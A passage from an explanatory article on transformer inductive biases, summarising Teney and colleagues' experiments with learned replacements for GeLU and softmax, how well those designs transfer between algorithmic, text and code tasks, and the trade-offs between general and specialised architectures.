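Tools give models exact arithmetic and a way to act on the world, such as editing a file or sending a message. Written reasoning gives them extra sequential steps and a place to keep intermediate results, and current models depend on it heavily. Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning by default, and its makers advise leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens. Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it. In that setup, the reasoning text is part of the model's working state, and losing it is like erasing the state of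 a recurrent network.

### Optimizing a transformer for one dataset

Tools don't change which functions the network itself learns easily. Teney and colleagues tested whether the standard transformer's biases are the best available for any given task, and whether a design that suits one task also suits others.

They changed the network's nonlinear functions, without which it would be little more than a linear model. In the feed-forward layers of a GPT-2-style transformer, this function is GeLU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. In attention, it is softmax. The researchers replaced GeLU with a curve $\phi$ made of straight segments whose corners training could move. For attention, they wrote the output at position $i$ as

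$$\frac{\sum_j \kappa(q_i, k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \kappa(q_i, k_j)} ,$$

where softmax corresponds to $\kappa(q,k) = e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt d}$. Their version uses $\kappa(q,k) = \phi'(q)\cdot\phi'(k)$, with a second adjustable curve $\phi'$.

In the method's first stage, the network learns its weights from most of the training data while the curves adapt to a held-out part, for example 20%. Several networks with different random starting weights share the same curves, so the curves can't suit just one set of weights. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the curves and train a new network from scratch, on the same task or another one. The curves are then part of the architecture, like GeLU, and any advantage comes from a better inductive bias.

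Teney and colleagues first applied this to eight small algorithmic tasks, averaging results over six random seeds. The new designs learned ordinary addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times as fast as the standard transformer. On some tasks, they removed most of the wide variation between seeds seen with the standard transformer. In nested arithmetic, they also solved test cases that the standard transformer missed even after fitting its training data perfectly. On some tasks, they stayed accurate in narrower networks.

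The researchers then trained each design on every other task. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in test accuracy relative to the standard transformer, after a fixed number of training steps.

| Design optimized for | Memorizing pairs | Addition | Nested arithmetic | Finding an item in a list | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing pairs | +43 | +9 | −4 | −10 | −15 |
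| Addition | +17 | +15 | +29 | +7 | +13 |
| Nested arithmetic | +9 | +9 | +22 | +13 | +17 |
| Finding an item in a list | +1 | −8 | −6 | +12 | +15 |
| Copying | 0 | −11 | −11 | +11 | +19 |

Teney and colleagues conclude that few of the designs' benefits transfer except between closely related tasks, and that many designs do worse than the standard one on other tasks. The memorizing and copying rows fit this pattern.

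The full results support a shared design more than this summary suggests. Designs tested on tasks they weren't made for did worse than the standard transformer in 13 of 56 cases. The design optimized for addition matched or beat the standard one on all eight tasks, as did those for reversed addition, nested arithmetic and balanced brackets. Specialization still helped on some tasks. On memorizing, for example, the addition design gained 17 points and the specialized one gained 43. Because the researchers measured accuracy after a fixed number of steps, some of these gains reflect faster learning, and longer training might erase them.

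### Text and code

On ordinary language, the standard transformer was much harder to beat. The researchers repeated the experiment on seven datasets of children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, and Java and Python code, splitting some into characters as well as into larger tokens. Only new feed-forward curves helped consistently. Learned replacements for softmax matched it at best. A search that started from an exact copy of softmax barely changed it, which suggests that softmax is close to a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement.

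For two-layer networks trained on the children's stories, the best curve raised next-token prediction accuracy from 63.7% to 64.4%. The gain was larger early in training. Code benefited relatively more than prose, perhaps because it shares more of the systematic structure of the algorithmic tasks.

These gains carried over much better. A curve optimized on any of the text or code datasets lowered perplexity on Java and Python by 3% to 12%, and the best curve for Python was optimized on Wikipedia text. The only arithmetic curve in this comparison, optimized on the nested arithmetic task, made a network much better at arithmetic but raised perplexity on every text and code dataset, by 13% to 358%.

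The standard transformer is therefore far from the best design of its kind for algorithmic tasks, but close to a good one for language, where minor changes can improve it slightly. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with current language models and that differences between architectures may vanish with more data. Their search also covered only two kinds of function and left out some common designs, such as feed-forward layers that multiply two signals.

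They leave open whether specialization has to hurt performance on other tasks so much. They say the obvious next step is to optimize one set of curves for several tasks at once. The addition design did well on the other algorithmic tasks, which is a reason to expect some success. Combining arithmetic with language is doubtful because the arithmetic design failed on text, although the search that produced it did not include any text.

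### The case for one design and the case for several

The practical argument for a general design is that a language model has to handle every task with one set of weights. A design that speeds up arithmetic is a poor choice if it makes the model worse at poetry, because developers can't predict which one users will need next. Calculators and written reasoning already let models handle many algorithmic tasks without changes to the architecture.

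Shared designs also benefit from shared software. Barber points out that a team can reasonably test a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower than the old one, but probably not one that runs ten times slower, so it needs at least partly optimized code before it can tell whether the idea is worth pursuing. The Qwen team had to write such code for Gated DeltaNet, and its version processed text two to three times as fast as the existing one. The need for optimized code favours established designs for reasons that have little to do with their inductive bias, so the standard transformer may look better than it would in a fair comparison.

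Specialized designs make sense where one network does one job. Networks that predict forces between atoms never need to write prose, so they aren't hurt by a built-in assumption that would harm a language model. A good bias also helps more when the network has to be small, as Teney and colleagues found when they narrowed their networks.

Hybrid models combine layers with different biases in one network, and training determines how much the network uses each. People still choose the proportions of the layer types, based on average scores across a set of tests, so the design that is best on average can do worse than another on particular tasks, as Qwen's did on EvalPlus.
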